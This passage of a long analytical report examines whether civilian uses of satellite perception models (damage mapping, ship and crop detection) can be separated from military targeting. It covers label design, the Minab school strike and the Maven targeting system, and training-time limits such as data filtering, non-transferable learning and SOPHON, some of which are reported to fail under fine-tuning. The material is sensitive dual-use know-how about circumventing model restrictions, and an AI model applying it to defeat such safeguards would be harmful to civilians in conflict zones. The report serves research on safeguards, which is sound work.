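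A garbling can't help anyone. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* (2017) explains that a user who has the original can always garble it themselves and act on that, so they can match any result the degraded version allows. *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) states that a garbling can therefore only lower a user's expected utility or leave it unchanged.

Degrading a damage map cannot improve it for a relief team. At best it does no harm, and only when the missing detail would not have changed any of the team's decisions. Rounding the scores can meet this condition. If the builder publishes only whether each score is above 0.1, a coordinator whose threshold is 0.1 loses nothing, while a user who needs 0.95 can no longer pick out the buildings that are almost certainly damaged. But an engineer planning demolitions loses the same information, and the change does little to stop a strike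 planner looking for intact buildings, who still gets a list of those with low scores.

Random errors can harm the civilian user more than the military one. Suppose the builder uses the low threshold and randomly flips 10% of the labels in the town of 10,000 buildings. Alerts rise from 875 to 1,700, and the share that are right falls from 46% to 22%, because the flips add many false alarms among the thousands of intact buildings. For the strike planner checking 100 buildings that the army has already hit, the flips add only a few false alarms, and the share of "intact" labels that are right falls only from 67% to 59%.

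Conversely, if one source is not a garbling of another, it is strictly better for some decision. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) proves this by constructing such a decision. A builder may therefore do better by offering civilian users a different output than by weakening its existing one. For example, a map of blocked roads is not a garbling of a map of damaged buildings, because nobody could draw it reliably from the building labels alone. The road map may serve a convoy driver better and reveal less about a particular strike.

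### Measuring what an output reveals

Privacy researchers face a similar problem. Makhdoumi, Salamatian and colleagues (2014), in *From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel*, consider a person who wants to share data with an analyst without revealing a related private fact. The analyst is both the legitimate user and the possible adversary, as the readers of a public map can be. For a perception model, let X be the fact civilian users need, S the fact military users need, and Y the output the builder releases.

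The mutual information I(X;Y) is the average amount, in bits, by which seeing Y reduces uncertainty about X. In the town where 5% of buildings are damaged, learning a building's true state reduces uncertainty by 0.29 bits on average. The model's label at the low threshold provides 0.12 of those 0.29 bits.

The privacy funnel chooses the output that reveals as little as possible about S while still giving at least R bits about X:

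minimise I(S;Y), subject to I(X;Y) ≥ R

Makhdoumi and colleagues also prove that a small I(S;Y) limits how much anyone can gain by using Y to guess S, as long as the penalty for a wrong guess is bounded. The builder therefore doesn't need to know how bad each mistake would be for an army, but does need to know which fact the army wants. The calculation also doesn't account for other information the army may have.

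How far the leak can shrink depends on how closely the two facts are related:

I(S;Y) ≥ I(X;Y) − H(X|S)

H(X|S) is the uncertainty about the civilian fact X that remains for someone who already knows the military fact S. If the two facts are identical, H(X|S) is zero, and every useful bit the builder releases is also a leaked bit. If they are unrelated, H(X|S) is as large as it can be, and the builder can release everything about X without leaking anything about S. In between, it may be possible to release something useful with no leak, which *Bottleneck Problems* (2020) calls perfect privacy. *Structure and Complexity of Perfect Functional Representations* (2026) studies when a release can provide the full H(X|S) bits without any leak.

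To find a good output, Makhdoumi and colleagues start by releasing X in full and then merge its values two at a time. At each step they merge the pair that reduces the leak most while keeping at least R bits about X. The method is simple to run, and they tried it on US census data, but it may not find the best possible output.

### Ships, crops and buildings

The civilian and military uses of ship detection can be partly separated. Suppose a model finds 1,000 vessels in a satellite image: 600 fishing boats, 350 cargo ships and 50 warships. A fisheries officer looking for illegal fishing needs to know which are fishing boats. If the model labels all three types, it also identifies every warship, leaking 0.29 bits per vessel about which ships are warships. If the builder merges cargo ships and warships into "other", the officer can still identify every fishing boat and the leak falls to 0.07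 bits. A navy looking for warships then has 400 candidates, one in eight of them a warship. The builder can't reduce the leak further without making the fishing label less reliable.

The merger works less well if the military user wants to find cargo ships, as a force blockading a port would, because seven out of eight vessels labelled "other" are cargo ships. Leaving "other" vessels off the map wouldn't help much, because anyone with their own image of the area could compare it with the map and see which ships were missing. A coastguard searching for a boat in distress and a navy tracking ships both need the position of every vessel, so for them ship detection is no more separable than building damage.

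Crop mapping can largely be separated from military use. A food agency forecasting a harvest needs to know which fields contain wheat, and that information reveals little about where troops or vehicles are. The builder can also use coarse images, such as those from the EU's Sentinel-2 satellites, a common free source for crop maps. Their pixels are 10 metres wide, so a tank would fill about one. According to *Unsupervised detection of building destruction during war*, methods that use images with 10 to 20 metre pixels have trouble reliably identifying the destruction of individual buildings.

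Still, the separation isn't complete. Fields that farmers have abandoned may show where the fighting or the minefields are, and a map of tall maize can show where soldiers could hide. An army trying to starve a region could use the crop map directly, although Article 54 of Additional Protocol I forbids destroying crops to deny food to civilians. The separation also applies only to the maps, because others can retrain the backbone of a published model for military use.

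The two uses of building damage data cannot be separated when both users need to know about individual buildings. The rescue coordinator and the strike planner both ask whether the same building is standing, so X and S are the same fact and H(X|S) is zero. Erasing the concept of damage from the model would take it away from both users.

Civilian and military users need different facts only when the civilian users need something less specific. A shelter planner, for example, can work from the total number of damaged homes in a district. Even a total can reveal damage to a single building. If it rises from 40 to 41 the day after a single strike, the strike planner can tell that the building was damaged. Delaying the map would not separate the rescue coordinator's use from the strike planner's, since both need it quickly.

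Builders can apply the same test to other models. They write down what each user needs to know, then train a second model to predict the military fact from the proposed output alone. If the second model does little better than guessing, the uses may be separable, though a stronger model or extra data could still reveal a connection. If it does well, builders can merge or coarsen the output and repeat the test to see how much civilian users would have to give up to separate the uses.

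### Disaster models tested on war damage

Models trained on disasters perform worse in war zones, but researchers have found that this is easy to fix. Differences in how war damage and disaster damage look are therefore unlikely to keep the two uses apart.

Risso and colleagues tested disaster-trained models on 6,310 buildings in Mariupol. The models came from the winning entry in the xView2 contest and had been trained on xBD, with no examples of war damage. Their F1 scores for sorting buildings into three levels of damage were between 38% and 47%. Training on other parts of Mariupol raised the best score to 59%. The disaster-trained models performed worst on moderate damage, which the team attributed to real differences between war damage and disaster damage.

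But a strike planner may need to know only whether a building is damaged at all. In detecting damaged buildings, the disaster-trained models had F1 scores of 74–86%, and training on Mariupol raised this only to 84–88%. The team chose the worst-hit part of the city, where damage was common, so these scores would probably be lower across a whole city.

Gapp, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Fine-Tuning For Building Damage Assessment with High-Resolution Optical Satellite Imagery*, tested a newer model on six areas of Ukraine, with 5,075 buildings that they had labelled by hand. They trained it on xBD and artificial images of damage. Its F1 score for grading damage was about 0.76 on unseen disaster images and between 0.17 and 0.42 in Ukraine. It was better at finding the buildings, with scores of 0.59–0.79. The damage score combines four grades, and a low score on one grade can pull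 down the total, so a score of 0.17 does not mean that the model was wrong about most buildings.

The team then fine-tuned the model with 12 labelled buildings for each of the four grades, training only the final layer and a small set of added weights. They estimated that the labelling would take half an hour, and the training took about six minutes on one graphics processor. In the four areas with enough buildings for this test, the damage score rose by 0.07 to 0.36, with the biggest gain in Mariupol, from 0.13 to 0.49.

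The problem also occurs with natural disasters. *BRIGHT*, a public dataset, covers 14 events, including the war in Ukraine, and pairs ordinary images from before each event with radar images from afterwards. Chen, Song and colleagues (2025) used it to score models by how well the areas they marked overlapped with the correct ones. The models averaged 48–52% on events they had trained on and less than 40% on new ones. Among the new events, Ukraine and the 2023 hurricane in Acapulco both had some of the lowest scores. *Improved MambdaBDA Framework for Robust Building Damage Assessment Across Disaster Domains* (2026) reports similar failures. A model trained on xBD had a damage score of 20% on Hurricane Ida and almost zero on the Turkish earthquake, although it recognised intact buildings there very well.

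Relief teams therefore have to overcome the same gap as armies, which is why HASTE's slower method trains a new network for each scene. A builder who kept war images out of the training data would gain little protection, because an army could label the 48 buildings it needed in half an hour and use its own strike records to decide where to look for damaged ones.

One difference between disasters and war may last longer. A strike can damage one building and leave its neighbours intact, while an earthquake or flood usually damages many buildings close together. A model trained on disasters may therefore learn to judge a building partly by its surroundings. *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery* (2026) tests for this with 1,466 artificial images. Each shows part of Indonesia's Palu region before the 2018 earthquake, with one damaged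 building pasted in from an image taken afterwards. The paper also proposes an addition to existing models that makes them rely more on the building itself. That would help both a relief team looking for a single collapsed house and a strike planner checking a single target.

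## Choosing the labels

A builder can first discourage military use when choosing the labels, because a model cannot output a class that nobody has given it. Leaving out a class is easy at this stage because training has not started. How much this discourages military use depends on how easily someone else can add the missing class later.

### What a label set decides

Label sets differ in how finely they divide objects. One dataset may have a single class for ships, while another separates ferries, tankers and warships. Who applies the labels also matters. Volunteers draw most of OpenStreetMap, a free map of the world, while a defence agency may rely on secret reports. Each label describes the ground on a particular date, and the ground can change afterwards.

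Annotators can apply some labels, such as "building", from a picture alone. "School" describes how people use a building, which annotators can only infer from a picture. "Military objective" is a legal conclusion that depends on the circumstances at the time. A model can learn to reproduce any of these labels, but for a school or a base it learns the annotators' judgments, including their mistakes.

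Functional Map of the World, a satellite dataset sponsored by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, sorts sites by use into more than 60 classes, including "military facility", "hospital", "educational institution" and "place of worship". Each marked site gets one class, so an annotator has to label a military hospital as either a military facility or a hospital, although the laws of war protect it as a hospital.

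### Leaving military classes out, or merging them

Public datasets of satellite and aerial images treat military objects in different ways:

| Dataset | Classes | Treatment of military objects |
|---|---|---|
| xView | 60 | No military class, though it separates many kinds of truck, ship and building machine |
| DOTA (first release) | 15 | Broad classes such as "plane", "ship" and "large vehicle" |
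| FAIR1M | 37 | "Warship" is a separate class |
| Functional Map of the World | More than 60 | "Military facility" is a separate class |

xView came from the Defense Innovation Unit and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the same bodies that helped with xBD. A label set without military classes is therefore no sign that the military has stayed away. An army can add its own classes in private.

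Leaving a class out of the labels affects what a detector learns, because the detector treats everything unlabelled in a training image as background. If the images contain unlabelled tanks, it learns not to detect them.

A classifier that must choose one class for every picture behaves differently. It typically turns its raw score z_k for each class k into a probability:

p_k = e^(z_k) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

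The probabilities always add up to 1 across the listed classes, so the model has to assign an armoured vehicle to one of them, perhaps "excavator". If it labels most armoured vehicles that way, and the area has few real excavators, a user can read "excavator" as "armoured vehicle".

Merging labels has the opposite weakness. A model that finds every large vehicle also gives the positions of the armoured ones, and sorting small cut-out pictures is much easier than searching a whole region. Merging worked for the fisheries officer in the previous section because the officer did not need to know what the other ships were. It works badly for a relief planner who has to count fuel tankers. It also removes distinctions that protect people, such as the one between an ambulance and other vehicles.

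A builder can test whether leaving a class out makes a difference by labelling a few examples of it, training a new head on the model's features, and adding examples until the head is useful. The builder then does the same with the best publicly available backbone. If both need only a few dozen examples, leaving the class out protects nobody. If the builder's model needs far fewer examples than the public one, releasing it gives a military user real help, whatever its label set contains.

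The Microsoft lab easily adapted its method to burned vehicles, and Gapp and colleagues easily adapted theirs to Ukraine, which suggests that most models would fail this test. Neither case involved a class that a builder had deliberately removed, but restoring one would use the same method.

Military users can also find labels elsewhere. MSTAR, a collection of radar images that the US military paid for in the 1990s and later released, includes Soviet-made tanks and armoured vehicles. MAR20, a newer public dataset, covers 20 types of military aircraft. Ordinary maps also help, because anyone who knows where military bases are can crop satellite images of them to use as labelled examples. *How Online Maps Lay Bare the US Military Bases Targeted by Iran* (Vandermeersch, 2026) found detailed and potentially sensitive information about US bases in the Middle East on public mapping platforms.

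### How few examples a new class needs

The OlmoEarth models, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, show how far pretraining has reduced the need for labels. Herzog, Bastani and colleagues (2025) trained them on 285,288 samples from around the world. Each sample covers a square 2.56 kilometres wide over one year between 2016 and 2024, with images from up to three satellite systems at 10 metres per pixel. The models learn by predicting hidden parts of the data from the visible parts.

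The team tested the models on research benchmarks and on tasks from seven partner organisations. The simplest test left the backbone unchanged and gave each new place the label of the known places with the most similar embeddings. In this test and a similar one that trained only a simple head, OlmoEarth beat 12 other models on 15 of 24 tasks. When the whole model was trained further, it came first on 19 of 29 tasks.

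The best-known result concerns mangroves, coastal forests that grow in salt water. Global Mangrove Watch, which maps them worldwide, had about 5.8 million labelled samples. Andrew Howe, who manages the OlmoEarth programme, said that Ai2 fine-tuned the model on 10,000 of these samples and exceeded the project's earlier performance. Geo Week News' *Ai2's OlmoEarth Platform Aims to Improve Environmental Monitoring* (2025) quotes him as putting this at 0.1% of the data, but it is about 0.17%. The article gives no accuracy scores to show how large the improvement was.

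The model also needed more information about mangroves than the result suggests. Herzog and colleagues trained OlmoEarth to predict satellite images and six kinds of map, including WorldCover, a European Space Agency land-cover map with a mangrove class. The model had therefore probably been trained on mangrove labels before fine-tuning. Mangroves are also easy to map with 10-metre pixels, because a forest covers many of them.

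A class left out of the final label set may still appear in the maps used to train the backbone. OpenStreetMap, another of OlmoEarth's six maps, has tags for military land. Herzog and colleagues also used it to choose their training locations, drawing up to 10,000 squares for each of 120 kinds of feature, from roads to geothermal power plants. A builder who drops military classes from the head should check what the backbone was trained on and whether anyone chose training locations because they were military.

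A small organisation could produce ten thousand labels. Gapp and colleagues estimated that labelling 48 damaged buildings takes half an hour, and at that pace one person would need about 100 hours. Military labels may take longer if annotators need special knowledge, but an army or an armed group is likely to have people who can recognise its enemy's equipment.

### Classes named in words

Open-vocabulary models can remove even that work. SAM 3, which Meta released in November 2025, takes a short phrase such as "yellow school bus" and outlines every matching object in an image or video. A text encoder turns the phrase into numbers, and the detector compares them with the features of the image. The user can also draw a box around one example to find every similar object.

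SAM 3 estimates separately whether the named thing appears in the image at all and which parts of the image match it. The score of each candidate is the product of the two:

score = P(the thing is in the image) × P(this candidate matches, if the thing is in the image)

If the model gives a 10% chance that a photograph contains a school bus, a candidate that looks 90% like one scores only 0.09, because the model multiplies the two. This reduces false alarms when a user searches many images for something rare, whether the user is a relief team looking for tents or a soldier looking for vehicles.

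Meta trained SAM 3 on about four million distinct phrases. Deleting the word "tank" would not be enough to stop it from finding military vehicles, because a user could type "tracked vehicle with a turret" or draw a box around one in an image. A hosted service could refuse such requests if it recognised them. SAM 3's licence does not change what a downloaded copy of the model can find.

Naming a class in words does not always work well. Meta reported that without fine-tuning, SAM 3 performs poorly on specialist terms such as types of aircraft, particularly in unusual kinds of image. Satellite images taken from directly overhead differ from the photographs and videos that make up most of its training data. Users with an unusual target may therefore still need a few labels, but they can let the model draw the first outlines and then correct its mistakes themselves.

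### Adding schools and hospitals

A builder can add classes for places that nobody should attack, instead of hiding military objects. Giga, a joint project of UNICEF and the International Telecommunication Union, set out in 2019 to connect every school in the world to the internet. Many governments lacked a complete list of their schools, so Giga combined official records with models that detect schools in satellite images. Playing fields, yards and building layouts can all indicate a school.

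An army could use such a model to fill gaps in its no-strike list, but the errors would matter more than they do to Giga. Suppose a region has 1,000 schools among 51,000 buildings. At one threshold, the model finds 900 of the schools and wrongly flags 500 other buildings. Giga can check all 1,400 flagged buildings and end up with a much better list. If an army relied on the model for its no-strike list, the 100 missed schools would be at risk, because a planner may treat a building without a protective label as safe to attack.

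Lowering the threshold might find 980 schools but also flag 2,500 other buildings. Only 28% of the "school" labels would then be right, and planners who kept finding warehouses on the list might stop trusting it. A builder can reduce this risk by treating a label as a reason to check a site, and never treating a missing label as proof that a site is not a school. The legal presumption in favour of schools supports this approach.

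Protective labels can also endanger the places they describe. An armed group that wants to attack or occupy schools could use the labels to find them, and hospitals in Syria were attacked after aid groups had shared their coordinates. A builder might give the labels to aid agencies and publish only the number of sites in each region. That wouldn't work for Giga, which has to tell governments and internet providers where each school is.

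A school can close, move or take over a building that used to be something else. An outdated label may then be worse than none, because people act on it with confidence.

### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Associated Press article *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026) called the attack the deadliest reported strike of the war.

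The school building was once part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) Navy compound but became separate between 2013 and 2016, according to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis based largely on news reports. Satellite images showed a new fence, three public entrances and a sports field painted on the asphalt. The watchtowers were gone, and the walls were blue and pink. The school had also had an online presence for years.

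The US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) still listed the building as part of the base. Officers at Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs US operations in the Middle East, reportedly drew up coordinates from that entry without checking it against current images or intelligence. The IRGC Navy still used other buildings on the block, which were lawful targets.

Between 170 and 264 pupils were in school that morning. Just Security describes three missile strikes. After the first, the principal reportedly moved the children to a prayer room and called their parents to collect them, and the second missile hit that room. A UN fact-finding mission counted only two missiles. Munitions experts identified fragments consistent with Tomahawk cruise missiles, which only the United States is known to have used in the war.

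The death tolls differ:

- Human Rights Watch (2026) gave an early figure of at least 175 on 12 March.
- Just Security reports at least 165 schoolchildren, teachers and parents.
- Minab's prosecutor counted 156, according to Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, although the groups listed there add up to 155: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver and a pharmacy technician.
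- The UN mission's September report counted 157, including 123 children.
- Iranian state media reported 168, according to Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

The UN mission's figure is the most useful because it comes from an investigation independent of both governments. The Associated Press noted in September that there was still no final count.

### How the old label survived

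*Bloomberg узнало об ошибках США перед ударом по школе в Иране* (Shafirko, 2026), a Russian state media summary of a Bloomberg report, reports that a US intelligence analyst noticed the change and recorded it in a digital tool years before the war. That tool was not connected to the official database that the military uses to choose targets, so the correction never reached the commanders.

The Bosnian newspaper Dnevni avaz made a more serious allegation in *Žurba, zastarjeli sistemi i srezan tim za zaštitu civila* (2026), reporting that senior commanders knowingly bypassed database warnings that the intelligence was out of date. Both accounts could be true, since a warning that an entry is old is different from a note that the building is now a school. The difference also matters legally. According to Just Security, commanders are unlikely to be criminally responsible under international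 law unless someone had specifically warned them of the wrong classification.

Early suspicion for the school strike at Minab fell on AI. In March, Albergotti reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Semafor, 2026) that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed human analysts. The compound had probably been on a list of targets that the US compiled over decades. Military lawyers review that list, and people check the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice something odd, they can ask for computer vision software to compare old and new images. Albergotti could not establish whether anyone did so at Minab.

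Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can take in more information than human reviewers and a simple internet search could have revealed the school. That is plausible for a system asked to search, but the argument does not apply to one that accepts the old database entry without checking it.

In September, Bloomberg reported on an internal review that put some of the blame on trust in AI. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), people involved in the review told Bloomberg that military records still listed the school as an IRGC facility, and that Palantir's Maven system then included it among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. Some CENTCOM staff placed too much confidence in those recommendations. Maven had also cut work on target lists from hours to minutes.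 Vedomosti's *Bloomberg* (2026), another summary of the report, lists late updates of satellite images among the causes.

Both accounts say that the old label came from people and that people approved the strike, but they differ on how much Maven mattered. If reviewers would have accepted the database entry anyway, Maven only made the process faster. If they checked less carefully because the site appeared as a recommendation, the software helped cause the deaths. Bloomberg's sources, who had seen more of the evidence than Semafor's could have in March, support the second explanation for at least some staff. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that a human made the final decision, but that does not show what the person relied on.

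The software had changed, and specialists in preventing civilian harm also did not assess the site before the strike. Bloomberg linked the missing assessment to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role.

### The inquiries

According to Just Security, a preliminary US military inquiry found that American forces were probably responsible and that outdated target data caused the error. President Trump had at first blamed Iran. In May, CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said the incident "correlated" with a US attack.

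The Pentagon had still not published its full findings by 23 October. It opened an independent investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. That article cites a CNN report that the military had delayed a related intelligence review. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported the demand from Congress on 13 July. In October, *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (Common Dreams, 2026) reported a plan to hold the report back until after the midterm elections.

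The UN mission concluded in September that the school building was the intended point of impact, and was not damaged by a stray missile or an attack on the compound next door. This fits the explanation that the building was mislabeled. The mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. The Associated Press quotes a UN statement that describes the crime as launching indiscriminate attacks, while EconoTimes describes it as directing an attack at a civilian object. The White House and the State Department rejected the findings.

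Just Security's analysis is more cautious about war crimes, which generally require intent and knowledge, but it considers the failure to verify the target a separate violation of the laws of war. The United States is not a party to Additional Protocol I, but its duty to verify targets is widely accepted as customary law. Relying on a years-old entry is hard to reconcile with that duty when the target is a fixed building and ordinary satellite images show what it has become. The analysis suggests a US military court could more realistically try someone for dereliction of duty, which does not require intent to hit a school.

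The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises Bloomberg's reporting, describes dozens of changes that CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made to Maven. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Staff also use more public information and recheck planned targets before a strike.

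However, Maven cannot correct the official databases. An analyst may therefore see a warning in Maven while the old entry stays in the database for the next person or program to use. The analyst's note about Minab similarly failed because it was in a different system from the label that people acted on.

### Dating and rechecking labels

The DIA's entry was a database record, and there is no evidence that it came from a perception model. But a perception model's labels can go out of date in the same way. A "military facility" label at Minab would have become wrong without any change to the roof. A model trained on such records could also repeat the error at sites no analyst has looked at.

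A simple calculation shows how quickly this adds up. Suppose that a fraction r of sites changes use each year, at a constant rate, and that nobody updates the list. The share of labels that are still right after t years is about

e^(−r×t)

If 1% of sites change use each year, about 9.5% of the labels are wrong after ten years, or about 950 in a list of 10,000. Keeping the errors below 1% would mean rechecking every site about once a year. The real rate of change is unknown and probably higher in war, when schools become shelters and armies move into civilian buildings.

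Each label should have two dates: the date of the image or record that supports it and the date someone last confirmed it. A single "last updated" field is not enough, because a clerk can correct the spelling of a name without looking at the building. Civilian models have this problem too. OlmoEarth's training images span 2016 to 2024, while WorldCover describes 2020 and 2021. Because maps go out of date, Herzog and colleagues use them only during training and rely on satellite observations alone when the model is in use, which avoids part of the problem.

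The record for each label should include its source, such as a ministry's list, an annotator looking at an image, or a model with its version and score. Otherwise, two copies of the same old entry can look like independent confirmation. If one agency's database feeds a recommendation system and a planner checks the recommendation against that database, the planner has only checked the entry against itself.

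Who must recheck a label depends on what they want to use it for:

| Use | What to recheck | Who should do it |
|---|---|---|
| Counting damaged homes for relief | Whether the image is recent and the building outlines are complete | The analyst who makes the map |
| Training another model | Whether each label matches the date of its image | The person who assembles the dataset |
| Keeping a no-strike list | Whether schools or hospitals have opened, moved or gone missing from the list | Military staff, using information from local authorities and aid agencies |
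| Choosing a target | Whether the site is a military objective now | Targeting officers and lawyers, using current images and other sources |

When a label expires, it should become "unknown", so that an old "school" label does not turn into permission to attack and an old "military" label does not remain a reason to attack. HASTE already has a comparable class for buildings hidden by clouds. A correction should also reach every copy of the label, which is easier if each site has a permanent identification number and there is one official record that other records refer to.

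A builder can put these fields in the same file as the labels, and a hosted service can refuse to return a label that has expired. But someone who downloads the file can delete the dates and keep the class. Dates also don't help if a commander sees the warning and goes ahead, as Dnevni avaz alleged. The builder can still leave out classes such as "military facility" that a civilian task does not need and nobody has promised to keep up to date.

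## Limiting the model during training

Leaving a class out of the labels doesn't stop someone else from adding it later. Since about 2021, researchers have tried to build the limit into the model. They train it to do a permitted task well and a forbidden task badly, and some try to keep it bad at the forbidden task even after someone else trains it further. They have mostly tested these methods on text, X-rays, faces and pictures of everyday objects. There seem to be no published tests on satellite models.

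A good limit should barely reduce accuracy on the permitted task and should keep accuracy on the forbidden one low, both on release and after fine-tuning. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, proposed a way to measure the effect of fine-tuning:

gain = (best accuracy starting from the released model) − (best accuracy starting from a random network)

Both accuracies are for the forbidden task, with the same number of labelled examples and fine-tuning attempts. If the gain is zero or less, the released model gives a forbidden user no advantage. For an ordinary backbone the gain is large, so a few dozen labels are enough to make a damage detector.

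### Filtering the training data

The most direct limit is to remove the forbidden subject from the data before training starts. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) describes a filter for captioned pictures that first dropped every picture whose caption named the object. It then used CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a phrase, to drop pictures that probably showed the object under another name, such as a zebra captioned "giraffe". This removed at most 9% of the data. The image check still missed some objects, including toothbrushes, and the language part of the model could still recognise the removed objects by name.

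Most of the evidence on how long the effects of filtering last comes from language models. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) covers models trained on data with text relevant to biological weapons filtered out. These models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments), and were more than ten times as resistant as models restricted only after training. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that removing single tokens worked better than removing whole documents, and that token removal became more effective as the models grew.

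*DETER* (2026) goes beyond filtering by suppressing a subject, in this case medicine, while the model trains. It measures protection by how much medical text someone would need to bring the model up to the level of an unfiltered one. Stronger suppression at first raised that amount with little harm to general performance. Past a certain strength, it harmed general performance and added almost no protection. The trade-off was better for larger models.

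Removing data can also make a model perform worse. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that large language models with enough training did best on the full pool of data, including text that the usual quality filters would reject. The study covered low-quality text, not text on dangerous subjects, but it suggests that a builder shouldn't assume the discarded data was useless.

These results probably do not carry over to perception models. The token-level study notes that its filter removes text related to a subject, which is not quite the same as removing an ability. A language model trained without text about a pathogen lacks facts that it cannot easily work out. A damage detector needs few such facts, but it does need features that distinguish an intact roof from a broken one, and a backbone such as DINOv2 can learn those from almost any large image collection.

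Satellite images are easier to filter in one way, because each comes with a place and a date. A developer could remove every image tile that contains a known military base, or every image of a city during a war, without relying on captions. But a model could still learn to recognize runways and hangars from ordinary airports, and models trained only on natural disasters already detect war damage fairly well.

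### Making a model fail on some images

Non-transferable learning starts from two sets of images, one permitted and one forbidden. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Transferable Learning*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2022, designed it mainly to protect companies' models from unauthorised use. Training minimises

L = L_S − min(β, α × L_A × L_dis)

L_S is the model's error on the permitted images, and L_A is its error on the forbidden ones. Because L_A is subtracted, training pushes the model to do well on the permitted images and badly on the forbidden ones. The constant α sets how much the L_A term counts, and β caps the term so that it cannot dominate training.

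L_dis measures the distance between the features that the model computes for the two sets. It is a scaled and capped version of a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD = E[k(z, z′)] + E[k(u, u′)] − 2E[k(z, u)], where k(a, b) = e^(−‖a − b‖²)

Here z and z′ are the features of two permitted images, u and u′ are those of two forbidden images, and E is the average over many pairs. The value of k is close to 1 when two images have similar features and close to 0 when they don't. If the two sets overlap completely, the terms cancel and the MMD is 0. If each set forms a tight cluster far from the other, the MMD approaches 1 + 1 − 0 = 2.

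Without a distance between the features of the two sets, training might change only the classifier, the last part of the model, and leave the features much the same. Anyone with a few labelled examples could then fit a new classifier. Pushing the features apart is meant to make that harder.

The team tested the method on five collections of handwritten, printed and photographed digits, two sets of images of everyday objects (CIFAR-10 and STL-10), and VisDA, which has 12 kinds of object. In the digit tests, accuracy on the forbidden collection fell to between 7% and 19%, compared with about 10% for guessing. The largest fall was from 97.0% to 11.7%. In that test, accuracy on the permitted collection fell from 91.3% to 89.2%, and in the other digit tests it fell by less.

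Wang and colleagues also made a version for builders who have no forbidden images. It generates variations on the permitted images and trains the model to fail on these variations, so that it fails on anything unfamiliar. This worked on most of the digit collections, although in one case the model still recognised 39% of the forbidden digits. The method would be a serious handicap for disaster mapping, because every new disaster is unfamiliar and damage models already do badly on places they were not trained on.

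In a third version, the model works only on images that carry a faint pattern. An image supplier could add the pattern to the scenes it releases for relief work. In tests on digit images, accuracy was 89–99% on the permitted collection with the pattern and no higher than 43% on any other images. The team did not study whether someone could forge the pattern. In practice, this version restricts use by controlling who receives marked images, and the model can still do the forbidden task.

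Wang and colleagues showed that the limit survived six methods for removing ownership marks from models, but those methods differ from deliberately training the model for the forbidden task. When another team tried such training in 2024, the limit disappeared. *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning* (2025), a survey, tested five ways of limiting a model like this on nine datasets. Further training on permitted images did not directly restore the forbidden ability, but none of the five could fully resist training on labelled forbidden images.

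### Training against simulated fine-tuning

Henderson and colleagues tried to fix this by simulating the forbidden user during training. At each step, their algorithm fine-tunes a copy of the model on the forbidden task, measures how well the copy does, and changes the original so that the next copy will do worse. It also trains the original on the permitted task to keep it from losing everything it has learned.

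The researchers' test used a very small language model, BERT-tiny, and a collection of professional biographies. The permitted task was to identify a person's profession, and the forbidden task was to identify their gender. They first replaced every pronoun with "they" or "their", because otherwise even a random network could identify gender with over 90% accuracy after ten examples.

Sixteen steps of simulated fine-tuning were enough to protect the model against up to 1,000 steps of real fine-tuning. Even with 50 attempts to find good settings, the forbidden user did only about as well with the protected model as with a random network. An older method, which tries to remove the gender information without simulating fine-tuning, offered no protection. The protected model did better than the ordinary BERT-tiny on the profession task, but that comparison favours it because its training had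 included that task.

The team noticed a problem that also applies to damage maps. The easiest way to make a model with only two possible answers fail is to train it to give the wrong one every time. But a model that reliably calls damaged buildings intact and intact buildings damaged is as useful as a correct one, because the user can just swap the labels. The algorithm therefore corrects for swapped answers before it counts the model as having failed.

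Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *SOPHON*, brought the idea to image classifiers. (The name comes from a supercomputer that aliens use to sabotage science on Earth in a Liu Cixin novel.) SOPHON minimises

−(error on the forbidden task after simulated fine-tuning) + μ × (error on the permitted task)

The constant μ sets how much weight the permitted task gets. In each cycle, the algorithm simulates 50 rounds of fine-tuning with varying settings, then restores performance on the permitted task. It repeats this cycle 800 times.

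The usual measure of error works poorly for the forbidden half because its corrections grow as the model gets worse, which makes training unstable. SOPHON describes two replacements whose corrections shrink instead. One uses the forbidden labels and suppresses only the task they define. The other needs no labels and pushes the model towards giving every class the same probability, but it suppresses every classification task on the forbidden images. That would be too broad for a satellite model, because those images may show the same towns that relief teams need to map.

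In the main test, the permitted task was classifying images from ImageNette, which has ten easy classes of photographs, and the forbidden task was classifying images from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of animals and vehicles. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned each model on CIFAR-10 in three ways, each for 20 epochs, or passes through the training data. The table gives the best of the three results.

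| Starting point | Permitted accuracy on release | Forbidden accuracy on release | Forbidden accuracy after 20 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random network | – | – | 62.7% |
| Ordinary model | 99.6% | 9.3% | 85.1% |
| Non-transferable learning | 90.2% | 10.3% | 86.7% |
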